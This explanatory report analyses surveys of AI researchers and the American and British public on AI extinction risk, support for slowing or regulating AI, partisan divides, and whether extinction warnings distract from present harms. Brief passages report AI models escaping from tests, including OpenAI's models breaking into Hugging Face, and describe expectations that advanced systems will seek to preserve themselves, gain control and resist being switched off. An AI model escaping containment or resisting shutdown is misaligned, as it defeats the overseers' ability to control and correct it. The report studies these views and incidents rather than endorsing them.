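| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

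The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. In the last row, researchers asked about AI destroying humanity through loss of control gave higher answers than those asked about AI destroying humanity in any way. But one way can't be more likely than all the ways put together. A gap of this size would rarely arise by chance, and the same thing happened in the 2022 survey. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

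Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap of about 70 years.

They also discuss a 2023 study by Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some of the graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of the other graduates. Grace replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a fair point about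 rounding, but AI researchers might still give much lower numbers after seeing the same examples.

Headlines about extinction also omitted that the question covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents commented on other disasters, which suggests that extinction's share may be low.

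### One worry each

The UCL survey let people answer in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use, meaning deliberate harm, was the most common at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use, which the team calls "misuse" (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as "normal technology", a phrase from an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

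The 3.4% for existential risk depends on how the team defined its categories. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12.0%, more than malicious use. That total is too high, because it counts some answers twice and includes worries well short of catastrophe, such as relying on badly aligned AI for important decisions. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

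Combining categories also raises the count of ordinary worries. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. That is about twice the share that mentioned fears about AI itself, even when those fears are counted as broadly as possible. This comparison is more robust than the 3% figure.

The survey doesn't show what the other 97% think about extinction, because respondents could name only one worry and weren't asked how likely each danger was. The results are also older than their March 2026 publication suggests. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the fieldwork came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It also came two years before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. The survey was only in English, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organizations, so it is weak evidence of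 what people think at the companies whose employees backed Coxon.

About 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who doubted that AGI was inevitable were five times as likely to name hype as their main worry. But researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting very powerful AI doesn't necessarily make a researcher cautious.

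### Giving extinction 5% and naming something else

A researcher might think there is a 90% chance that criminals will do serious harm with AI in the next ten years and a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause extinction. If 100 such researchers took both surveys, their median extinction estimate in the AI Impacts survey would be 5%, but in the UCL survey they would all name malicious use, not extinction, as their greatest worry.

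About half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey rated eleven possible problems. Of that group, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Researchers could evidently worry about these problems and also give extinction some chance.

One in ten respondents gave at least a 25% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If only people this pessimistic had named existential risk in the UCL survey, about 10% would have named it, which is between the narrow count of 3.4% and the broad count of 12.0%. The samples are too different for this to prove much, but it shows that both results can be right.

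Most researchers evidently don't rank their worries by expected deaths, or don't mean the 5% chance of extinction literally. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, while a 90% chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 900,000. Anyone who ranked worries this way would name extinction first even at odds of one in a thousand. People also worry more about dangers that are close and that they might do something about, and it isn't obviously a mistake to give less weight to a number they made up for a survey.

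Experts' concern about a risk can also differ from how severe they think it is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5%. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 as a concern but twentieth in severity. This may be partly because all the experts chose concerns, but only specialists in each risk rated its severity.

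### Optimists who want more safety work

Most AI researchers expect AI to do more good than harm. In the UCL survey, 54% said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 33% said the two are about equal and 9% said the risks are greater. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought machines that outperform people at everything were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. But nearly half of that 68% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

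Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how large they thought AI's risks and benefits were. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Only 9.5% of the scientists were sceptical of AI, compared with 25.3% of the public. Scientists in the largest group would look enthusiastic in a survey that covered only benefits and alarmed in one that covered only risks.

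Optimism about AI is also compatible with support for safety measures. The Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of 1,013 AI experts with the American public found that the experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Many respondents cared about AI's risks even though most of them (76%) thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

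In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70% of the researchers asked about safety research wanted society to give it a higher priority. More than half called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But as in 2016, respondents didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

### What separates worried experts from unworried ones

Field's survey of 111 experts found two camps. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. They also wanted AGI sooner than those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. The second camp was more concerned and expected advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control. The survey measured agreement with statements and didn't ask for p(doom), so it shows which experts were more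 concerned but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

Field suspected that sceptics hadn't encountered the argument. He asked experts about "instrumental convergence", the tendency that would lead systems with different goals to resist being switched off, and 63% had at most heard of the term. He also asked about scalable oversight, one of the problems illustrated by the cleaning robot. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

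He concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. The strongest correlation between knowing a safety term and rejecting a sceptical statement was 0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in those answers. Familiarity was almost unrelated to agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers, about a tenth of the sample, may account for much of the pattern, because they know these terms from their jobs and strongly rejected the idea that AI can always be turned off. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety.

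A sceptic could argue the reverse, that worried people don't know enough machine learning. Experts who knew more about Markov random fields, an advanced topic in machine learning, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about. That correlation was 0.28, nearly as strong as the one Field stresses.

Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. The texts barely changed anyone's opinions. A few pages may be too little to change an expert's mind, and only 87 people got far enough to be useful for the comparison. Still, if people were sceptical only because they hadn't heard the argument, reading it should have had some effect.

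### People who work on existential risk

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on the subject surveyed its attendees, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

It would be misleading to say that safety leaders consider AI five times as dangerous as other researchers do. The summit's question covered extinction from any cause, and one respondent was thinking mainly of disasters such as nuclear war after civilization collapses. Another put extinction itself below 10% and attributed most of the risk to disempowerment. People also go to such a summit because they already take the danger seriously.

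When asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 chose the danger of people using AI to seize power. Despite the 25% figure, they leaned slightly, on average, toward spending less on the danger of misaligned AI taking over. Several had reservations about the question, and some may have wanted to move money toward neglected problems without thinking the others less serious.

### Signs of change in 2026

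More recent evidence suggests that researchers have become more concerned, though none of it repeats the questions from 2023 or 2024. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier labs. Most saw serious risks in automating AI research. In 17 of the interviews, people feared that development would outpace humans' ability to understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

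After Coxon's resignation, some researchers gave estimates of extinction risk far above the survey medians. Klainerman cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates can't show how common such views are, because people with moderate estimates have less reason to announce them.

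Another survey, of national security experts rather than AI researchers, asked whether the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was acceptable instead of how likely it was. Most respondents judged the risk to be at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). This question has an advantage over asking for p(doom), since two people who both say 5% may disagree about whether 5% is too much.

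In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace while 38% chose a faster one. Comparing the two results may overstate how much opinion has changed, because the 2023 question covered all AI progress and the newer one covered only the frontier. Researchers may also want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks, without expecting extinction.

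## What does the public fear from AI, and what will it support?

In April 2023, about 60% of Americans surveyed by YouGov supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. That October, only 35% of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey wanted slower AI progress. The questions were too different for a close comparison, but the public seems to have wanted AI to slow down before most researchers did. How much of this has to do with extinction is harder to tell, because pollsters ask about extinction in so many ways that polls from September 2026 alone give headline figures from 17% to 73%. Many people who want AI slowed are also thinking of other things, such as their jobs.

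### One question since 2023

The best evidence that opinion has changed comes from YouGov, an online polling firm that has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The wording stays the same, so a change in the answers probably reflects a change in opinion.

YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI could end the human race on April 3, shortly after the pause letter. Critics objected that the preceding question had quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The following week, YouGov surveyed another 1,000 people, moving the pause question to after the one about extinction and letting people answer that AI couldn't possibly end the human race. One in ten chose that answer, but the share who were concerned didn't change. YouGov (2023) asked again that November, MarketingProfs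 reported the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published two more results.

| Date of poll | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | About 1,100 | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The 10-point fall by late 2024 is too large to be chance, and is firmer evidence of a quiet period than commentators' impressions. The rise in 2025 is barely large enough to be convincing. If it was real, it came before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book and more than a year before Coxon resigned, so people had started to worry again without a famous warning to prompt them.

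Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put the figures at 61% and 44% in September 2026, after Coxon's posts. The comparison covers only two dates, so it doesn't show whether liberals' concern rose gradually or all at once that September.

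### Concerned, likely or a moderate risk

Polls by other firms can't extend YouGov's trend, because results depend heavily on wording. Even a single poll can support several headlines. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, the week after Coxon resigned. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. An editor could accurately write that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans see a danger. News reports used the last figure and rounded it up to about two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) went further, although a person can think a risk is moderate without being terrified of it.

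Questions about concern tend to give higher figures. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 30, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Someone with a single opinion about AI risk can count as worried in one poll but not in others, depending on the question. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 3% chance that AI will destroy humanity, and this bothers her. She would tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, which puts her among its 73%. She would probably tell Politico's pollsters that the risk is small, so she would not be among their 63%. She would also say no to the online magazine The Argument, which asked voters whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses that poll, in which only 27% said extinction was likely.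 Wording may not explain the whole gap, since The Argument finished its poll in early June, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

A broader question also drew more agreement in 2023. In one YouGov poll, 46% were concerned that AI could end the human race. A month later, 61% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity, according to Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*. "Risks to humanity" could include mass unemployment, so more people could agree with it.

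"Somewhat concerned" is also a low bar. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. AI ranked fifth of nine threats, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). People also aren't always concerned about threats they consider likely. While 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, only 42% were concerned about it.

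Naming a cause seems to raise concern by itself. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, 43% were concerned, compared with 66% when it asked about nuclear weapons alone. AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk showed a similar inconsistency.

### Age and experience with AI

In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI causing human extinction, twice the share among those 65 and older. Concern was also higher among people who used AI tools at least somewhat often (63%) than among those who never used them (37%). Young people are more likely to use AI, so these may be partly the same finding.

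The age pattern differs on other questions. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, 73% of voters 65 and older were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But three months later, Ortutay and Sanders reported more concern about the speed of AI among people under 30 than among those 60 and older. Some older people may be more concerned than excited because little about AI excites them, even if they don't expect it to kill anyone.

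Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes toward AI had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that about half or more of every age group was more concerned than excited about AI. It also found that excitement had dropped in every age group since 2021.

### People with AI, or AI by itself

Americans worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% had no opinion. In CBS News' September poll, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that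 people would use the models to do it.

AI researchers ranked their worries in a similar order, though the public may have a simpler reason for its ranking. Most people have met or heard of a swindler, but few have dealt with a machine that wouldn't obey them. A survey that makes people choose between the two worries doesn't show how many have both.

More ordinary fears are much more common than either. In a March 2026 YouGov poll about technology in general, 84% of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, while about 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job, and described self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots kill people,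 and said that people related to it. A pollster could accurately record him as worried about extinction or about work.

The September warnings don't seem to have made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives. In March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after Coxon's posts and the companies' call for a slowdown, the figure was 53%.

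In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. About half of the people in Politico's poll thought that leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while only 26% called the warnings marketing. Believing these warnings is a good reason to distrust the people building the technology.

### Why so few voters rank AI as a top issue

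In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. If 27% of voters really expect AI to end humanity, the issue ought to dominate elections. Political scientists call the importance voters give an issue its salience. Salience often matters more than opinion, because politicians can safely ignore a view that changes nobody's vote.

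Voters who thought AI was likely to end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority. Jain reports that 25% of voters expected extinction but didn't rank AI among their top issues, which leaves about 2% who expected it and did rank AI there. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because the originals are rounded.

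The headline of Jain's article says that these voters "don't care", which is unfair. A question that asks for two issues can't record a third, and people who can't pay the rent understandably rank human extinction lower. Some may expect it to happen after they are dead. Others probably said "likely" without much thought, or see no point in worrying. Theusch said of AI that he didn't have "anything I can do to control it".

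Voters worried about AI don't have a clear party to vote for either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that in a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

Jain thinks AI's low salience could change quickly, and compares it with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but it wasn't clear how badly this would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it. The comparison works best for a harm that reaches many people at once, such as mass layoffs. A model escaping from a test affects almost nobody directly, and several had escaped by September without any obvious effect on daily life.

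The Argument's figure predates those incidents and Coxon's resignation, so it may be too low now. Later measures of importance don't show whether it is. About 8 in 10 people in the late-September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they were rating goals for AI policy, not comparing AI with inflation or health care. The prominence of data centers in the midterm campaigns doesn't show it either, since many people were complaining about electricity prices.

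### Slower, but with rules

Support for caution is older and steadier than fear of extinction. In May 2025, 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). Around the same time, YouGov found that between 37% and 43% were concerned that AI would end the human race. If both polls were right, at least a third of Americans wanted slow development but were not concerned about extinction.

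Competition with China, Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown, doesn't persuade most people. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, December 2025) reported that 8 in 10 registered voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the late-September 2026 poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Slightly fewer than half thought competing with China should be a high government priority.

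Answers about whether to stop AI altogether are much less stable, because they depend on the alternative people are offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) showed this by presenting pairs of policies to 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. One of the policies was a ban on companies building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
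|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the same ban was 63% or 21%, depending on which other options were offered. Similarly, 57% of voters would ban local data centers if the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but 38% would if the alternative came with rules. Someone could therefore honestly cite these results to claim either that most voters want a ban or that few do.

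This explains why the September polls seem to conflict. Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing for the sake of its benefits. Pausing won by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

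The arguments included in a question mattered less, at least in 2023. YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of its question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question contained no arguments, 61% when it quoted the signers' fears, and 60% when it also quoted critics who said a pause would threaten enormously beneficial research.

Independent safety standards are more popular than stopping or slowing AI development. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet such standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The poll also found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails, including 74% who thought it very important. The first result is more informative because its question included a trade-off, while the second question left the guardrails undefined.

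The AI Policy Institute's figures need more caution. It surveyed volunteers from online panels and described the options in ways that favored its own side. "Standards" came with protections against biological weapons and loss of control, while "no regulation" made users responsible for anything illegal. It also asked people to agree or disagree with statements, which tends to inflate agreement because some people agree with almost anything. The 86% support it found for a guaranteed off switch in the most powerful systems came from a question in this format. Still, Quinnipiac found about as much support for standards without using these methods, so the institute's main conclusion is probably right even if it overstates the size of the majorities.

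Americans agree more on the need for AI safety rules than on who should write them. Gallup found in 2025 that 97% of Americans thought AI safety should be subject to rules and 72% wanted independent experts to test systems. But only 54% said the government should make the rules, and 53% said companies should make them together. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, half of voters wanted states to regulate AI until Congress acted, 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% wanted to bar states from regulating it.

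### Are the parties moving apart?

Until recently, people's concern about AI had little to do with their political party. In an October 2025 study, Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Polls from 2026 suggest that this is changing.

Between late 2024 and August 2026, Republicans overtook Democrats in their confidence that AI would act in the public interest. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want it in Charge* (2026) reported that the share of Democrats who were confident fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence barely changed, so the total alone would not have shown this reversal. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*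 (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

In polls from June to September 2026, the parties look more divided on some questions than on others. Some of these polls compared parties, while others compared liberals with conservatives or 2024 voters for Kamala Harris with those for Trump.

| View | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
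| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% of Democrats | 54% of Republicans | 22 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| Development should pause (The Express Tribune) | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
| At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (The Express Tribune) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
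| AI needs strict regulation (Rutgers) | 62% of Democrats | 57% of Republicans | 5 |
| Powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute) | 88% of Democrats | 83% of Republicans | 5 |

Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about how serious and urgent the danger from AI is than about whether to regulate AI. But Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. Republicans support some measures more than Democrats do, particularly those that sound like national security policy. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI.

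The president's position is one likely cause of the split. Since returning to office in January 2025, Trump has treated AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about extinction. Voters often follow the leaders of their own party and react against those of the other. The timing fits this explanation, because the Rutgers reversal happened between late 2024 and August 2026, so it can't be a response to Coxon. People's own experience with AI may also matter. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of very conservative people used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal people.

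Republican voters haven't simply adopted Trump's view, however. More than half of them think AI is developing too fast, and Labow reports that only 31% of all adults approve of how Trump is handling AI. Support for regulation may look bipartisan partly because most of these questions describe a measure without naming the politicians who propose it. A bill with a well-known Democrat's name on it would be a harder test of whether Republicans want strict rules.

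### Britain

British polls show a similar mix of unease and support for regulation, though Britain has a different party system. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026 and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it, and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. After the warnings in September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was rising. These results can't show whether Britons fear extinction as much as Americans do, because people can be afraid of AI without expecting it to kill everyone.

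According to *UK Compass*, 85% of the British public want stronger laws to make AI safe, and only 10% are confident in voluntary guidelines written by the industry. *UK Compass* also asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six specific issues. People preferred regulation on four of them, by ratios ranging from three to one to seven to one, and were almost evenly divided on the other two, digital identity and access to National Health Service data. People may find it easier to demand strict rules for a technology company than for data that might improve their own medical care.

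## Do extinction warnings help or hurt concern about present harms?

Many Americans worry both about extinction and about more ordinary harms from AI, such as losing their jobs. According to the distraction argument, these worries compete, so the more people talk about machines wiping out humanity, the less anyone does about the harms AI causes now. Researchers in AI ethics, a field that studies problems such as discrimination, surveillance and working conditions, have made this argument since 2023. Experiments have mostly contradicted the claim that extinction warnings make individuals worry less about present harms. The claim that the warnings draw institutions' funding and regulation away from those harms is much harder to test.

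### A reply to the pause letter

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded to the pause letter within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title refers to their 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that it ignored harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and the theft of data to train models. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" encouraged people to hold software responsible instead of the companies that build it. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate, and they wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers and workers traumatized by filtering models' outputs.

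Sarah Myers West also objected, in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, that the pause letter distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were among AI's main risks, but wrote that the letter presented a futuristic version of each and left out the version already hurting people. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by automated management software as harms AI already causes, and accused corporate labs of steering regulators toward imaginary scenarios.

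More recent versions focus on the companies, which critics accuse of promoting extinction talk to avoid regulation. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender told the BBC that AI companies were in effect saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental damage and labor exploitation. Timnit Gebru made a similar argument that October in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), and said that leaders were marketing faulty, unreliable systems as superintelligent. Two days after Coxon's posts, Marcus wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI carried many real risks and that the constant focus on doomsday had made matters worse.

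The argument that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms is most convincing when it is about scarce time rather than anyone's motives. Suppose a legislature can pass one AI bill a year, and its members spend the year on models that nobody has built. The new law may do nothing about the facial-recognition software that got an innocent man arrested. This could happen even if the software's maker didn't plan it and the extinction warnings are true.

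In that example, legislators could have neglected wrongful arrests even if voters still worried about those arrests just as much. So evidence about voters' worries can't settle how extinction warnings affect laws and budgets.

### Five headlines about catastrophe

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses before running the experiments, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

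Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned the participants in each experiment to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

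Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be if they happened. The table compares people who read the catastrophe headlines with the control group. A positive number means the headlines raised the rating, and a dash means the article gives no result for that comparison.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
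|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

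Only one of the numbers in the last three rows is negative, though all of them should be if extinction talk distracted people. In May, people who had read about catastrophe thought that present harms would matter less if they occurred. That result deserves some weight because it only narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). Reading about the end of the world may have made losing a job seem less important. But the drop didn't reappear in June, in a larger sample. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that the June data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

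The control group's ratings are also evidence against the idea that extinction dominates people's thinking. In June, participants considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and present harms more likely. They rated the impact of both kinds about the same. Anyone who took a catastrophe for humanity literally should have rated its impact far higher, so people may have used the impact scale loosely.

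However, participants saw only five headlines, while the critics were worried about months of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions only once, in the same survey. Their rating scales let people give every risk a high score, whereas the distraction argument is about what happens when people have to choose. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, a claim that fits the evidence better than the article's title does.

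### Grants, summits and bills

A participant in these experiments could rate both kinds of risk at nine out of ten, but a foundation can't give the same dollar to two organizations. Most of the distraction argument is about choices like the foundation's. When Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed it, they found that critics attributed four effects to extinction talk:

- It increases hype and investment.
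- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they ask to regulate themselves.
- It helps companies steer public discussion toward the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

None of these is about what ordinary people worry about, so Hoes and Gilardi's results leave all four standing.

Swoboda and colleagues examined the supposed effects of extinction warnings, asking whether each had happened, whether the warnings had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear of extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They concluded that the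 distraction argument was largely unsupported but accepted that some distraction was possible. The paper isn't neutral, since one of its seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

Grants for work on present harms also show no collapse. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

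Some people in the field nonetheless describe a shortage. The HeraldNet opinion article *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself* reports a "crisis of funding and attention" in AI ethics, but links it to technology companies that discouraged their own ethics researchers from raising unwelcome concerns. The companies could have done this even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

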